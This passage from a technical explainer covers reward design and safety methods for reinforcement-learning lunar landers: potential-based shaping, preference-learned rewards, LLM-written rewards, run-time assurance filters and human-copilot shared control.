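The final step matters more because LunarLander replaces the last reward with +100 or −100, so it never subtracts the potential the craft has built up. In the earlier examples, the landing on the pad kept a final potential of +15 and scored 260, while the landing beside the pad kept −30 and scored 215. If the code used the safe form and set the potential to zero at the end, both flights would score about 245 without discounting.

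A strict repair would therefore remove the only part of LunarLander's reward that favors landing on the pad. The theorem preserves the best policies of the original reward, so any flaws in that reward remain, and LunarLander's original reward gives the same 100 points for a landing anywhere. A designer who wants landings on the pad would have to make the landing bonus depend on landing there before repairing the shaping.

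The repair can fail if the simulator and the learning algorithm use different values of γ. It can also fail if a timeout resets the potential to zero, because the jump from −30 to 0 would give a hovering craft 30 points for waiting. At a timeout, the learner should keep the last potential and estimate the rewards that would have followed.

The printed score also becomes misleading. Under the safe form at γ = 0.99, a craft that hovered at −30 for 1,000 steps would score about +130 undiscounted (calculated), even though hovering would be no more attractive than before. The success rule measures progress better.

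### Choosing a potential that helps

According to the Brown slides, a badly chosen potential can slow learning and waste exploration, even though it doesn't change the best policy.

According to Klassen, the ideal potential is the highest return the learner can expect from each state. The designer doesn't know that value, but a rough estimate may be enough. In one grid experiment, a move succeeded 80% of the time, so the potential was minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8. A square ten moves away had a potential of −12.5.

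LunarLander's potential is a poor estimate of this kind when the craft is falling fast. A craft 9.4 units up and falling at 6 units per second has plenty of room to stop, but its potential is −221. A craft falling at the same speed only 1 unit up has a higher potential, −95, even though it will hit the ground at about 4.6 units per second at full thrust (calculated). The shaping therefore rewards the craft for falling until it is too low to stop, and the learner gets no sign of the danger until it crashes.

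A designer could instead base part of the potential on how far the speed exceeds the reference speed for the current height. The craft would lose points as soon as it began falling too fast and regain them by braking. Unlike the rocket's penalty for exceeding its reference speed, this version could not change which policy is best. If the designer wants a larger safety margin than the best policy under the original reward provides, the ordinary penalty is the right choice because it can change which policy is best.

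Wiewiora shows in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner given potential-based shaping rewards makes the same updates as one that gets no shaping but starts with the potentials as its initial value estimates. The shaping therefore gives the learner a first guess that experience can correct.

Müller and Kudenko (2025) show that the benefit of shaping depends on the learner's initial value estimates and on the task's own rewards, and that adding a constant to every potential can increase that benefit. In the hovering example, a learner whose estimates all start at zero would receive +0.30 points of shaping per step and might keep hovering for some time. Adding 30 to the potential of every state before the end would reduce that reward to zero without changing the best policy (calculated).

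### How experts tune rewards by hand

Potential-based shaping still requires the designer to choose the original reward. The most accurate choice is often 1 for success and 0 otherwise, but such rewards are hard to learn from, as *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) points out. Designers replace them with more frequent rewards and adjust those until training works.

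Booth and colleagues observed experts tuning rewards by hand. The experts overfitted their rewards, so a reward tuned by watching one learner may not suit another. They also judged each state and action separately, by how good it was compared with the others, whereas the algorithm maximises total reward.

The second habit would fail in a hypothetical lander whose designer, wanting it to touch the pad, gave it 1 point per step for each leg in contact. The craft could stand on the pad and pulse an engine to avoid coming to rest, collecting 2 points per step. At γ = 0.99, that is worth about 200 points, twice the bonus for coming to rest (calculated). LunarLander avoids this because leg contact is part of its potential, so a craft that stays standing earns nothing more for contact.

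### A score for the reward itself

*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* tests a way to catch such mistakes before training. A person watches pairs of recorded flights and picks the better one in each pair. The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient (TAC) then measures how often the reward function gives the preferred flight the higher return. Without ties, it is

TAC = (agreements − disagreements) / number of pairs

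A reward that agrees with the person on 12 of 15 pairs scores 0.6. Complete agreement scores 1 and complete disagreement −1.

In the study, 11 reinforcement-learning practitioners, all with a master's degree or doctorate, were asked to set the eight weights of a reward for the continuous version of LunarLander. One author acted as the expert and labelled 148 pairs of video clips. The participants saw 15 of these pairs. After every change of weights, all participants could see the return of each flight, and six also saw the TAC score.

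The researchers then trained landers on each participant's final reward, using five random seeds, and tested them in 125 flights per reward. A flight counted as successful if at least one leg touched down on the pad. This rule is lenient because it sets no limit on speed or tilt.

| | Without TAC score | With TAC score |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 5 | 6 |
| Average landing success | 20% | 63% |
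| Standard error | 20 points | 18 points |
| Average number of adjustments | 50 | 44 |

Among the five experts without the score, a mean success rate of 20% with a standard error of 20 points is possible only if one expert's reward got the lander onto the pad almost every time and the other four experts' rewards almost never did (calculated). Those four experts had little success even though they could see which flight in each pair earned more.

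The difference between the groups had a p-value of 0.042 in a one-sided test. A two-sided test would roughly double that, so with 11 people the result is only suggestive. Participants with the score also reported a workload about 30% lower. They still had to make dozens of adjustments. The paper is inconsistent about the number, which its introduction gives as 40.

### Learning the weights from preferences

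The same paper tries to remove the manual work by training the reward function to maximise TAC. Counting agreements gives a learning algorithm nothing to follow, because a small change in a weight usually changes no counts. The method, Soft-TAC, replaces each count with a smooth curve:

score for a pair = tanh(α · (return of preferred flight − return of other flight))

Here tanh rises from −1 to 1, and α sets how steeply. The usual alternative, the cross-entropy loss, uses the difference in returns to estimate how likely a person is to prefer one flight over another.

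The two methods differ most when the reward is far from matching a label. Suppose the reward scores the flight the person rejected 5 points higher than the one they preferred, with α = 1. Cross-entropy pushes the difference back with a strength of 0.99, while Soft-TAC pushes with a strength of about 0.0002 (calculated), so the pair barely changes the reward under Soft-TAC. This helps if the person made a mistake or noticed something the reward can't measure, but it could also leave a correct label unlearned if the reward starts out badly wrong.

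The paper proves that Soft-TAC tolerates wrong labels as long as each pair has less than a 50% chance of being mislabelled. The proof applies as α grows without limit and assumes that some available reward agrees with every correct label. At very large α the curve becomes a step again, so training can only approximate the conditions of the proof.

On LunarLander, rewards learned from the 148 preferences led to a landing success rate of 70% with Soft-TAC and 50% with cross-entropy, but the ten training runs varied too much to show which method was better. Soft-TAC did about as well as the participants who saw the TAC score and clearly better than those who didn't. LunarLander's own reward led to a 100% success rate in the same test.

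The gap was also large in Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. Policies trained on Soft-TAC rewards earned about 1,011 points, compared with 2,540 for policies trained on the true reward. Preferences are therefore most useful when no good reward exists yet.

In a test in the racing game *Gran Turismo 7*, the choice of loss changed the reward's weight for progress along the track. The researchers labelled the faster lap as the better one and used each loss to set the weight. Cross-entropy gave a weight of 0.5, because large corrections from a few misfitted pairs cancelled the rest. Soft-TAC gave 7.0, and its cars lapped in about 271 seconds, compared with 278 for cross-entropy and 276 for the default reward.

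### Rewards written by language models

A language model can take over the trial and error as well. The best-known method is Eureka, which Ma, Liang and colleagues introduced in 2024. It works in a loop:

1. The model reads a description of the task and the simulator's variables, and writes candidate reward functions as code.
2. A learning algorithm trains a policy on each candidate.
3. The program sends the training statistics back to the model.
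4. The model revises the most successful reward, and the loop repeats.

This differs from the method of Hu and colleagues, in which the model rewrote the controller and left the reward alone.

The loop needs a lot of simulation. For illustration, five rounds of 16 candidates would take about 42 million steps if each candidate trained for the 520,000 steps that PPO needed to reach 90% success on LunarLander. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* cites training time as its reason for leaving such tools out of its user study.

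Although the designer no longer writes the reward, they still have to write the measure of success that the loop uses to choose between candidates, and that measure can be wrong too. If it ignored tilt at touchdown, as the success rule in the rocket's weather study did, the search could select a reward that produced leaning rockets.

Even a reward that matches the success rule perfectly may train a useless policy. For example, a reward of 1 for landing and 0 otherwise gives an untrained controller nothing to learn from. Heavy penalties on movement can also prevent learning, as they did for the simulated robots that barely moved.

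A low success rate alone is not evidence that a language model or a person has written a misaligned reward, because success also depends on the learning algorithm. In *Teaching Agents the "Principle", Not the "Reward"*, PPO learned to land reliably in still air using LunarLander's standard reward, while a version of SAC for on-off actions never learned to land. Both used the same reward, so a difference in how well the reward matched the success rule can't explain the gap.

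### Keeping the objectives separate

Every reward described so far adds its parts into one number, which fixes the trade-offs between them before anyone has seen the controller fly. In multi-objective reinforcement learning, the reward is instead a list with one number per objective (Mannion, Devlin and colleagues, *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*). The Farama Foundation's MO-Lunar-Lander provides such a list.

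Its documentation gives a range of 0 to −1 per step for both fuel components, whereas the standard penalties are 0.3 and 0.03. This suggests that the components record throttle and that the user chooses their weights. The calculated results below apply that interpretation to three landings from the earlier examples.

| Landing | Final reward | Shaping | Main engine | Side engines | Standard score |
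|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the pad, efficient | 100 | 192 | −100 | −60 | 260 |
| On the pad, slow | 100 | 192 | −350 | −60 | 185 |
| Beside the pad | 100 | 147 | −100 | −60 | 215 |

The efficient landing on the pad is at least as good as the others on every measure, so any sensible weighting ranks it first. The standard score ranks the landing beside the pad above the slow landing on the pad, but this order would reverse if the fuel penalty were less than 60% of its usual size. Reporting each measure separately lets the designer see this tradeoff and decide between the two.

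The shaping component still mixes distance, speed, tilt and leg contact, so a designer who cares about landing on the pad would need to add a separate component for that.

Adjusting weights can also miss a good compromise. Suppose three policies score (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) on two objectives. No weighted sum ranks the third policy highest, although neither of the others beats it on both objectives. A designer who wants balance can instead set a minimum for each objective.

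### Teaching target speeds without a reward

Prescriptive Policy Learning (PPL), the method in *Teaching Agents the "Principle", Not the "Reward"*, drops the return altogether. The designer supplies target values for three quantities: vertical speed, sideways speed and spin. PPL then scores each action by how much closer it brings them to their targets in the next step. For one quantity v with target v*, the score is

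δ = ½(v* − v)² − ½(v* − v′)²

where v′ is the value after the action. Suppose LunarLander's craft is falling at 3 units per second and its target is 2. Firing the main engine for one step slows it to 2.85 and scores +0.14. Leaving the engines off lets it reach 3.2 and scores −0.22 (calculated). The policy makes firing more likely straight away, without waiting to find out how the flight ends.

PPL divides the error in each of the three quantities by its own scale, then adds the resulting scores. An error of 1 metre per second in vertical speed therefore counts as much as an error of 0.5 metres per second in sideways speed or 0.3 radians per second in spin.

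The targets come from stopping formulas. The target descent speed is also lowered if the craft would otherwise reach the ground before it was above the pad, but never below the planned touchdown speed. The target spin rate is higher when the craft is far from its planned tilt and lower when it is close. The published formula and the code's constants limit the planned tilt to about 4° (calculated), compared with 23° in LunarLander's hand-written routine.

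One published formula for the planned deceleration needs checking before anyone reuses it. The formula is (a/2 − g)/2, where a is the main engine's acceleration and g is gravitational acceleration, and it assumes the engine fires on half the steps. With an average a of 17.5 units per second squared, the result is negative, because the engine has to fire on 57% of steps just to hold a steady speed (calculated). Either the experiments used a different value for a, or the printed formula is wrong.

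The table gives the average and standard deviation of each method's success rate over its ten training runs, and the number of steps the median run took to reach 90% success in a test during training. PPO-R is ordinary PPO with PPL's score as its reward.

| Method | Success, still air | Success, wind | Steps to 90%, still air | Steps to 90%, wind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPL | 100.0% ± 0.2 | 84.6% ± 3.0 | 19,700 | 29,300 |
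| PPO | 98.8% ± 1.5 | 81.2% ± 26.3 | 520,000 | 790,000 |
| DQN | 57.2% ± 30.5 | 25.2% ± 28.0 | 135,000 | 390,000 |
| SAC for on-off actions | 0.0% ± 0.0 | 0.0% ± 0.0 | never | never |
| PPO-R | 0.1% ± 0.1 | 0.0% ± 0.0 | never | never |

PPL's clearest advantage is how fast it learns. In wind, it beats PPO by only 3.4 points on average, well within the variation between PPO's training runs, but PPL is far more consistent. The wind was also mild, set to a strength of 5 rather than LunarLander's default of 15.

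The figure of 29,300 steps in wind somewhat overstates PPL's performance, since its policies finished with a success rate of 84.6%. Each test during training used only 50 flights, so a policy with a true success rate of 85% could pass 90% by luck.

About half of PPL's failures in wind were timeouts before touchdown. At 0.8 metres per second, the slowest vertical target, the craft would descend from its starting height in about 12 of the 20 seconds allowed (calculated). The policies that timed out must therefore have descended more slowly than their targets. Correcting sideways speed in the wind may have left them less time to control their descent, since the craft can fire only one engine at a time.

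### Why the same signal fails as a reward

The shaping theorem may explain why PPO-R almost never landed. If the targets never changed, δ would be a change in potential, and the scores would cancel over the flight, apart from discounting. Without an underlying landing bonus, every policy would then earn nearly the same return.

The targets change as the craft moves, which creates a loophole like the bicycle's. The craft earns points for correcting an error but loses none when the target moves away from its current speed. Suppose the target is always to move sideways towards the pad, at a speed of half the distance to it per second. A craft that swung 2 units to either side of the pad every 6.3 seconds would earn about 6 points per swing before scaling, while one that stayed still above the pad would earn nothing (calculated). PPL avoids the problem because it never adds up the scores of later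 steps.

This explanation is untested, because the paper doesn't describe what the failed PPO-R landers did. But it fits a result from the paper's obstacle-avoidance task, where PPO-R fired its thrusters on 115 of 116 steps, compared with 86 for PPL, as if it were constantly making errors and correcting them. PPO-R still passed the obstacles in at least 96% of episodes, so the loophole doesn't always make a policy fail.

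PPL depends on the designer knowing roughly how the task should go, which gives it an advantage over PPO that the comparison doesn't control for. Learning did add something to the targets on a simulated two-jointed arm, where the paper also tested a simple controller that followed the targets directly. That controller succeeded in every attempt without gravity. With gravity, it succeeded in only 69% of attempts, while PPL succeeded in 99.3% because it learned how much torque was needed to hold the arm up. The paper reports no such comparison for LunarLander, where the hand-written landing routine would be the natural baseline.

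The method also includes no incentive to save fuel. With gravity and disturbances, PPL's arm used 17.7 units of control energy. PPO and SAC, whose reward penalised torque, used less than 2 but usually missed the target. A lander with a limited tank would need an additional target for fuel, or a return to a summed reward.

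## What protects against failures that a better reward does not remove?

A lander can crash in conditions it never trained in, even if its reward ranks every flight correctly. The policy in the worked diagnosis, for example, had never trained in wind. A designer can reduce such crashes by varying the training conditions, adding a monitor that overrides dangerous actions, or dividing the controls between a policy and a person.

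### Training over varied conditions

At the start of each training flight, domain randomisation draws simulator settings such as engine strength, wind and sensor noise from ranges the designer set. The policy then has to find a way of flying that works across those ranges, as it did in the weather study by Chowdhury and Joshi.

Suppose engine strength in DreamLander's simulator varied by 10% either way. To stop from 10 metres per second, the craft would need 52 metres with the weakest engine, as in the earlier example, but only 33 with the strongest (calculated). If the observations don't include engine strength, the policy can't match its braking height to its engine. It either starts braking at 52 metres or higher on every flight, which wastes fuel when the engine is strong, or crashes when the engine is weak. A policy with memory could fire the engine early, measure how quickly the craft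 slows, and adjust its braking.

Training maximises the average return, so it won't necessarily settle on the safe height. If early braking loses 5 points on every flight but prevents a 250-point loss when the engine is weak, it raises the average only when weak engines appear in more than 2% of flights. A designer who cares about a rarer fault has to include it in training more often than it would really occur.

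Training from varied starting states also helps. In *Shared Autonomy with IDA* (McMahan, Peng and colleagues, 2024), expert policies for LunarLander and a simulated arm had more robust value estimates when trained from random starting states. Without that randomization, their value estimates were poor in unfamiliar states.

### Learning the approach before the landing

An untrained rocket that starts 1,000 units from the pad will almost never reach it, so there are hardly any landings to learn from. In their far-range study, the companion to the weather study, Chowdhury and Joshi therefore used a curriculum, a sequence of tasks that builds up to the full one.

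| Stage | Start | Task | Training steps | Episodes from earlier stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far approach | 1,000 to 1,500 units away | Hover about 300 units up, over the pad | 4 million | None |
| Soft descent | Near the pad | Brake and touch down | 2.5 million | 15% |
| Full task | 1,000 to 1,500 units away | Fly to the pad and land | 8 million | 20% |

The repeated episodes in the last column are there to stop the policy from forgetting what it learned earlier.

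The reward changes between the first two stages, which makes the old critic's predictions useless, and an untrained replacement could quickly spoil the flying that the actor has already learned. Chowdhury and Joshi freeze the actor for the first 100,000 steps of the second stage and train only the new critic. The third stage has the same landing reward, so it keeps the critic. (Their discussion section says that the critic transfers from the first stage too, which contradicts their description of the method.)

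The resulting policy landed far more often than their older one (99.98% of flights against 68.31%) and leaned by only 0.4° on average at touchdown, compared with 11.2°. It isn't clear how much of this improvement came from the curriculum, because they changed many other things at the same time:

| | Older policy | Far-range policy |
|---|---|---|
| Training stages | 1 | 3 |
| Training steps | 10 million | 14.5 million |
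| Discount factor | 0.85 | 0.995 |
| Observed numbers | 13 | 29 |
| Possible actions | 6 | 18 |
| Network weights | about 273,000 | about 40,000 |

The reward was also redesigned. The discount factor alone could account for much of the gap. A landing bonus 50 decisions ahead keeps 78% of its value with a discount factor of 0.995, but only 0.03% with 0.85 (calculated).

Chowdhury and Joshi say that their training curves confirm the need for the critic warm-up. The curves show the critic's errors jumping when the reward changes, but every curve comes from training with the warm-up, so none shows what would have happened without it. They call for the missing comparison with ordinary PPO on the full task, using comparable training resources, and for several random seeds.

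The curriculum may also have left a consistent aiming error. The average landing was 3.7 units from the pad's centre along one axis and 5.6 along the other, with a standard deviation of about 2 on each. If these are signed coordinates, the policy steered towards a point 6.8 units off-centre (calculated), whichever direction it came from. The landing bonus doesn't depend on distance from the centre, so correcting this error would have added little reward.

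### Checking each action in flight

A well-trained policy can still choose a fatal action. Run-time assurance places a filter between the policy and the engines. Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, tested several versions of it, which share the same steps:

1. Before the flight, the designer sets limits and defines a safe set, meaning the states from which the craft can go on obeying them.
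2. At each step, the policy proposes an action and the filter predicts where it leads.
3. If the prediction stays in the safe set, the action goes to the engines unchanged.
4. Otherwise, the filter sends a different action.

The safe set must exclude states that are within the limits but from which failure can no longer be avoided. A LunarLander craft that is 1 unit up and falling at 10 units per second hasn't crashed yet, but it needs nearly 7 units to stop. The paper's definition, as printed, is too weak because it requires only that some action lead to a state within the limits. It should require that the next state also be in the safe set.

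An explicit filter uses a formula for the safe set. An implicit filter needs no formula but takes more computing, because it simulates a backup controller from the predicted state and checks that the backup could keep the craft within the limits. The study's pendulum filter simulates up to 100 steps ahead for each action. At LunarLander's 50 decisions per second, that would be up to 5,000 simulated steps per second.

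A safety filter can replace an unsafe action in two ways. A simplex filter switches to the backup controller, while an active set-invariance filter makes the smallest change to the action that keeps the craft safe.

### A speed limit for LunarLander

Here is a simple explicit filter for LunarLander's craft (all its figures are calculated). The filter plans for a deceleration of 5 units per second squared instead of the average 7.5, and aims for a touchdown at 0.8 units per second, so the speed limit at height h is

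v_max(h) = √(0.8² + 2·5·h)

At a height of 2 units, the limit is 4.54. If the craft is falling at 4.5 and the policy selects no engine, one step later the craft would be at 1.91 units and falling at 4.7, exceeding the limit of 4.44 there. The filter rejects that action and fires the main engine, which slows the craft to 4.35.

In the continuous version, the policy might output 50% throttle, which is too weak to hold the craft up. A simplex filter would switch to full throttle, while a minimal-change filter would raise the throttle to 73%, just enough to meet the limit at the next step.

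The margin requires little extra fuel in this case. A craft that falls from rest at the starting height uses about 2 points more fuel if it obeys the limit than if it brakes at the last possible moment. A larger margin would use more, and an overly cautious safe set could rule out good approaches.

The guarantee depends on the model behind the formula. If the engine were more than 14% weaker than assumed, or the craft leaned by more than 31°, full thrust could no longer supply the planned deceleration. LunarLander's thrust is random, so no strict guarantee is possible. On an unlucky step the engine produces half its average thrust, which is less than the craft's weight, and the filter relies on the thrust averaging out across steps.

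The filter can also cause failures. The standard craft fires one engine at a time, so it cannot turn while the filter is making it brake. If the policy was about to correct a tilt, the craft stays tilted. The safe set therefore needs limits on tilt and spin as well as speed. A speed limit also cannot make a hovering craft land, because hovering does not exceed the limit.

### When a policy depends on its filter

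If a designer leaves the filter on during training, the policy may learn to depend on it. With the filter above, a LunarLander policy could keep the main engine off in every action it chose during the descent. The filter would do the braking, and the learning algorithm would reinforce the policy's choices as if they had produced the landing.

Hamilton and colleagues measured this effect by training 880 agents, ten for each of 88 combinations of task, algorithm and filter. In the docking tasks, a small spacecraft starts 100 to 150 metres from a larger one. It must come within 20 metres at less than 0.2 metres per second, while obeying a speed limit that decreases as it approaches. After training, the researchers tested each agent 100 times with the filter and 100 times without.

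These are the results for PPO on the two-dimensional task with an explicit simplex filter:

| Training method | Docked with filter | Docked without filter | Steps breaking the limits without filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, no safety penalty | 60% | 47% | 132 of 261 |
| No filter, penalty for breaking limits | 67% | 68% | 1 of 759 |
| Filter, no penalty | 85% | 83% | 155 of 230 |
| Filter, penalty for each intervention | 88% | 89% | 1 of 703 |
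| Filter, with its actions recorded as the policy's | 0% | 0% | 18 of 18 |

Agents that trained with a filter and no penalty still depended on the filter to obey the speed limit. When Hamilton and colleagues switched it off, these agents docked almost as often but broke the limit on two-thirds of their steps. Training with a small penalty for each time the filter intervened, 0.001 points against 1 point for docking, almost eliminated these violations.

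The penalty didn't always prevent agents from depending on the filter. When the same task used an implicit simplex filter, removing it cut success from 92% to 34% for agents trained without the penalty, and from 73% to 46% for agents trained with the penalty. In three dimensions, agents trained with the penalty did slightly better without the filter, docking in 92% of attempts compared with 89% when it was on.

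Recording the filter's actions as if the policy had chosen them worked badly with PPO. On the pendulum task, agents trained this way kept the pendulum upright for all 200 steps with the filter but only about 65 on average without it. Hamilton and colleagues suspect that the constant corrections kept the agents from exploring.

They conclude that dependence is partly a matter of chance, varying with the random seed. This is plausible, but the reported standard deviations in success rates don't support it. Any set of yes-or-no results with the same average would have the same standard deviation, so these figures don't show how much the ten agents differed.

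The filter's speed limit also didn't quite match the success rule. At 20 metres, the filter allowed about 0.24 metres per second (calculated from the published constants), but the success rule counted anything above 0.2 as a crash, so a spacecraft could stay within the filter's limit and still fail.

Hamilton and colleagues found that a well-designed reward generally mattered more for training than safe exploration did. Across all their experiments, penalising violations without a filter was the most consistent method. The simplest way to keep a controller from depending on the filter may therefore be to train it with the penalty and add the filter afterwards.

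Later work applies the filter to harder tasks. *Run Time Assured Reinforcement Learning for Six Degree-of-Freedom Spacecraft Inspection* (2024) covers a spacecraft that rotates as well as moves. Another approach, which *SCoCaT* (2026) takes to docking, is constrained reinforcement learning. It tracks a safety cost separately from the reward, and training typically maximises

return − λ·(safety cost − allowed cost)

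The program raises the penalty weight λ while the cost is above the allowed level and lowers λ otherwise, so the designer doesn't have to guess how large the penalty should be. The trained policy can run without a filter, but then nothing stops a bad action in flight.

### A copilot for a human pilot

In shared control, a person flies the craft and a learned copilot corrects the commands. Reddy, Dragan and Levine tested this in *Shared Autonomy via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), using a version of LunarLander with a randomly placed landing site. The pilot could see the site, but the copilot had to infer its location from the pilot's key presses.

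The copilot uses a form of deep Q-learning to estimate the value of each action. It discards those that are much worse than the best, then takes the remaining action closest to the pilot's command. An action a survives if

Q(a) − Q(worst) ≥ (1 − α)·(Q(best) − Q(worst))

where α sets how much freedom the pilot has. Suppose the worst action has a value of 0 and the best 10, and α is 0.6, so an action needs a value of at least 4. A pilot who steers left with the main engine off, an action worth 3, has the command rejected. If steering left with the engine on is worth 7, the copilot does that, which keeps the pilot's steering but adds the missing braking.

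Reddy and colleagues first tested the copilot with simulated pilots. One was slow to change its action, one sometimes chose the wrong action, and one steered towards the site but never used the main engine.

| Pilot | Landed alone | Crashed alone | Landed with copilot | Crashed with copilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 15% | 75% | 29% | 19% |
| Error-prone | 15% | 70% | 24% | 16% |
| No main engine | 0% | 100% | 6% | 65% |
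| None | – | – | 3% | 16% |

The copilot reduced the number of crashes by far more than it increased the number of landings. With the slow pilot, 53% of assisted flights ended in neither a landing at the site nor a crash, compared with 10% when the pilot flew alone (calculated).

After 20 practice flights, each of the 12 people in the human study flew 30 episodes alone and 30 with the copilot. Every participant landed significantly more often and crashed significantly less often with the copilot. Reddy and colleagues plot these rates but do not give the numbers. They had made the lander's legs more resistant to impact because the standard game was too hard for people. The copilot took full control whenever the pilot pressed no keys. Participants found it useful for avoiding crashes but somewhat inconsistent, and too aggressive in stabilising the craft, which slowed its descent.

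Expectations could have influenced such opinions. Schaff and Walter controlled for this in *Residual Policy Learning for Shared Autonomy* (2020) by comparing their copilot with a placebo, without telling participants which one they were using. Every LunarLander participant rated the real copilot above the placebo.

A copilot that corrects constantly may get in the pilot's way. McMahan and colleagues let their copilot act only when its action has a higher estimated value than the pilot's for every possible goal. If the craft is about to hit the ground, braking is better wherever the pilot wants to land, so the copilot intervenes. Steering left is better only for some landing sites, so the copilot leaves that choice to the pilot.

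Wizwand's *Human-in-the-loop Control on Lunar Lander*, a page on a site that collects benchmark results, lists these outcomes for the method's human tests:

| Control | Landed on target | Crashed | Timed out | Landed off target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot alone | 14.0% | 85.8% | 0% | 0.2% |
| Constant copilot | 68.2% | 3.6% | 13.8% | 14.4% |
| Selective copilot | 91.7% | 8.2% | 0.1% | 0% |

The page prints the last column as 20, 1,440 and 0. The table includes decimal points that are presumably missing from the page, which makes every row add up to 100%. The figures are second-hand and should be checked against the paper before reuse. Based on these figures, constant correction seems to have prevented the most crashes but also caused timeouts and missed targets, much like the slow descents that Reddy's participants complained about.

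McMahan and colleagues prove that selective help does no worse than the pilot alone when the pilot is nearly perfect, and no worse than the copilot when the pilot is very poor. The theorem does not cover pilots in between. It also relies on accurate value estimates, just as a run-time filter relies on an accurate model.

A copilot may suit only the kind of pilot it trained with. In simulations by Reddy and colleagues (*Shared autonomy via deep reinforcement learning*, 2018), the pilot that never used the main engine landed in 46% of flights with a copilot trained with it, and never landed with a copilot trained with the slow pilot. Training on each person's own flying could solve this, but Reddy and colleagues call the amount of data required a major weakness.

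### Giving each partner its own engine

*Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (Simmons, De Ath and Everson, 2026) instead divides LunarLander's controls between a partner, which fires the side engines, and a learned agent, which fires the main engine. Neither can override the other, so the agent can't rescue a craft that its partner has tipped too far. It has to brake in a way that allows for a clumsy partner.

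The agent trained with 45 simulated partners that have human limits. Each partner takes about 140 to 190 milliseconds to see and react, needs a pause between actions, and misses small changes in speed and tilt. In the earlier steering example, reversing a lean 0.15 seconds late caused an overshoot of 1.1 units. Varying the partners is a form of domain randomisation that changes the teammate instead of the physics.

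The reward also subtracts points for landing off the pad. With this penalty, the earlier landing beside the pad would score about 162 instead of 215, less than the 185 for the slow landing on the pad (calculated).

The comparison agents trained with partners from three other methods. PBT partners come from a population of agents that train against one another, FCP partners are saved at different stages of training, and a MARL partner learns alongside the agent itself. Simmons and colleagues then paired each agent with new partners:

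| Partners used in training | Average return with new partners of the same kind | With other kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Human-limited | 203 | 267 |
| PBT | 278 | 243 |
| FCP | 280 | 233 |
| MARL | 243 | 223 |

Only the agent trained with human-limited partners scored higher with other kinds of partner, which may only reflect that human-limited partners were the hardest for every agent to fly with. When Simmons and colleagues compared this agent with others, using identical partners that neither agent in the comparison had trained with, it scored about the same as the PBT and FCP agents and 27.5 points higher than the MARL agent. Training with slow, imprecise partners therefore did not measurably hurt its performance with capable ones.

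Whether it helps with people is still unknown. In a pilot study with 20 participants, the human-limited agents flew more like people than unrestricted agents did, but still differed from people about 3.5 times as much as two groups of people differed from each other. A study in which 100 people will fly with all four types of agent has ethical approval but has not yet taken place.

### Outside the simulator

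Reddy and colleagues also tested their copilot on a real quadrotor. Four people each flew 20 landings alone and 20 with the copilot, using only the view from the quadrotor's camera. The pilot had to land on a small pad with the camera pointing at a chosen object. The copilot received the pad's location but not the choice of object.

Assisted pilots landed successfully more often and crashed less often. The copilot first trained in a simulator that treated the drone as a point mass with perfect sensors and no outside forces, so even a crude simulator was enough for this task. Reddy and colleagues call the evidence mainly anecdotal because the study had only four participants.

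The test also left out most of what makes a rocket landing hard. Cameras around the room tracked the drone's position, and the copilot chose directions of travel and turns rather than motor thrust. The copilot never had to time a braking burn or recover from a tumble.

Dunlap, Hamilton and others have since tested run-time assurance on physical drones that stand in for inspection spacecraft. Their 2025 conference paper, cited in *Investigating the Impact of Observation Space Design Choices On Training Reinforcement Learning* (2025), demonstrates learned control with a safety filter. The inspection task doesn't include a touchdown.
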